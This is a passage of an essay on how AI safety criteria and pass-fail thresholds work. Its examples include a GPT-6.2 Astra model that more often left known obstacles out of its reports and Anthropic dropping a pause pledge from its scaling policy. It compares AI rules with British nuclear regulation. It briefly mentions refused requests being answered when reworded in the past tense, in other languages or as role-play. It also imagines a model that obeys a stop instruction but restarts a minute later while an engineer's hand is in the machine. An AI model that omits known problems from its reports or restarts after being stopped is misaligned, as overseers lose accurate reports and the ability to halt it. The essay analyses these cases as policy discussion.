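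This is roughly how a safety criterion should work. An employee who thought the standards were too strict could still have agreed that the model failed to meet them. But people outside the company would need the failure rates, the limits and the number of tests to check the verdict, and a report that the model was "less honest" includes none of these.

Whether a model passes can depend on the criterion's exact wording. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on most alignment tests, but it more often left known obstacles out of its reports. It would therefore pass a rule that required a new model to be about as well aligned overall as the previous one, but fail a rule that required it to be no worse on any measure.

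Like other if-then protocols, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy links safeguards to capabilities. It had included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026) reported that a February 2026 rewrite dropped this pledge, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The old pledge required a pause if tests showed that a model had a dangerous capability and that the safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, the same results can lead to a different decision, because the size of Anthropic's lead and the definition of "significant" also matter. A company three months ahead of its nearest rival might sincerely believe its lead is too short to risk, while its critics consider it ample.

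The change could be reasonable. If one developer stops while less careful rivals continue, the world may end up with the same dangerous capability and worse safeguards. Whether that would happen is partly an empirical question. But companies are most tempted to release a model too early when they face competition, so a pledge that lapses under competition is weakest when people need it most. Someone who thinks a company should never build what it can't make safe, whatever its rivals do, would reject the new policy even if the prediction about rivals were correct.

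The two decisions also show that it matters who controls the criterion. OpenAI applied its standards to a model it wanted to sell, and Anthropic rewrote a promise that might have made it lose its position. Either company could have done the opposite, because each had written its own rules and could change them, whereas ONR's licensees can't raise the legal dose limit when a competitor gets ahead.

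### Have the values only moved?

People who put values first can reply that a criterion still depends on a value judgement. Somebody who sets the limit at 10 ignored instructions per 1,000, instead of 2 or 25, has already weighed accidents against lost capability, and the tests only measure whether a system meets that limit.

This is true, but moving the judgement lets people settle the limit once, in public, before they know which models will pass. When two people disagree about whether to release a model, they can also find out whether they disagree about the limit or about the test results.

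A drawback of a pass-or-fail rule is that it hides how well each model did. It passes a model that ignores 9.9 instructions per 1,000 and fails one that ignores 10.1, regardless of which is more capable or by how much. If the government applies the limit for factories to every use, the office manager loses a model that would have suited her, even though her spreadsheets posed no danger to anyone. Publishing the full results alongside the verdict would reduce this problem, because buyers could still apply their own exchange rates to the models that passed.

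How much evidence can settle also depends on whether people accept the criterion. Suppose the developer, its customers and the neighbours of the chemical plant all accept the limit of 10, perhaps for different reasons. Once a large enough test shows that B is below the limit, they have nothing left to argue about under the rule. Evidence comes closest to settling a safety question in cases like this, because people have already agreed on the value judgement, or at least agreed to live with it.

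Suppose the developer wants a limit of 25 and the neighbours want 2. Evidence can still settle the dispute if a model's true rate is 1, which meets both limits, or 30, which meets neither. But B's rate is about 5, so it meets only the developer's limit, and more testing won't resolve the disagreement. A legislature can set a limit of 10, which B would legally pass, but the neighbours wouldn't be mistaken if they still said the law was too weak. Raman and colleagues cite a survey in which between 51% and 78% of experts thought third parties should set the thresholds for intolerable risks. A third party's choice wouldn't prove that the limit was right, but it would give the developer's opponents less reason to think that commercial interest had determined it.

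A criterion can also pass a system that the people who wrote it would call unsafe. Suppose a new model always halts within five seconds of a stop instruction but starts again a minute later, while an engineer has her hand in the machine. Under the rule's definition, it has ignored no instructions, so it gets a perfect score. The officials who wrote the rule are horrified, but their values haven't changed. They always wanted people to be able to stop machines safely, but failed to write that into the rule.

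Models trained to refuse harmful requests have answered the same requests when people put them in the past tense, in another language or as part of a role-play. Kaur distinguishes refusing particular wordings from avoiding the harm itself, and recommends that developers report how well a model does on new wordings as well as familiar ones.

When a criterion fails in this way, the evidence correctly shows that the model passed, but officials should still change the criterion. A developer or government could use the same justification to change any criterion that gave a result it disliked. One safeguard is to ask whether the officials would have included the new requirement from the start if they had heard about the problem without knowing which model had it. Here, they would surely have included "and stays stopped until a person restarts it". They should then retest every model under the new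 rule, including the ones they liked. A developer that wants to loosen a limit because its latest model just missed it would find this question much harder to answer.

British nuclear law also requires operators to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable, even when they have met every numerical target. This safeguard doesn't depend on anyone noticing the flaw in a number. A similar duty for AI would require the developer to add a cheap, effective restart lock even though its model had already passed. But deciding what is reasonable means weighing the cost of a precaution against the harm it would prevent. ONR lets cost-benefit analysis, weighted in favour of safety, inform that decision, but tells inspectors not to accept it as the whole argument. An inspector and an operator may therefore agree on the cost of the lock and the number of injuries it would prevent, but still disagree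 about whether the law requires it.
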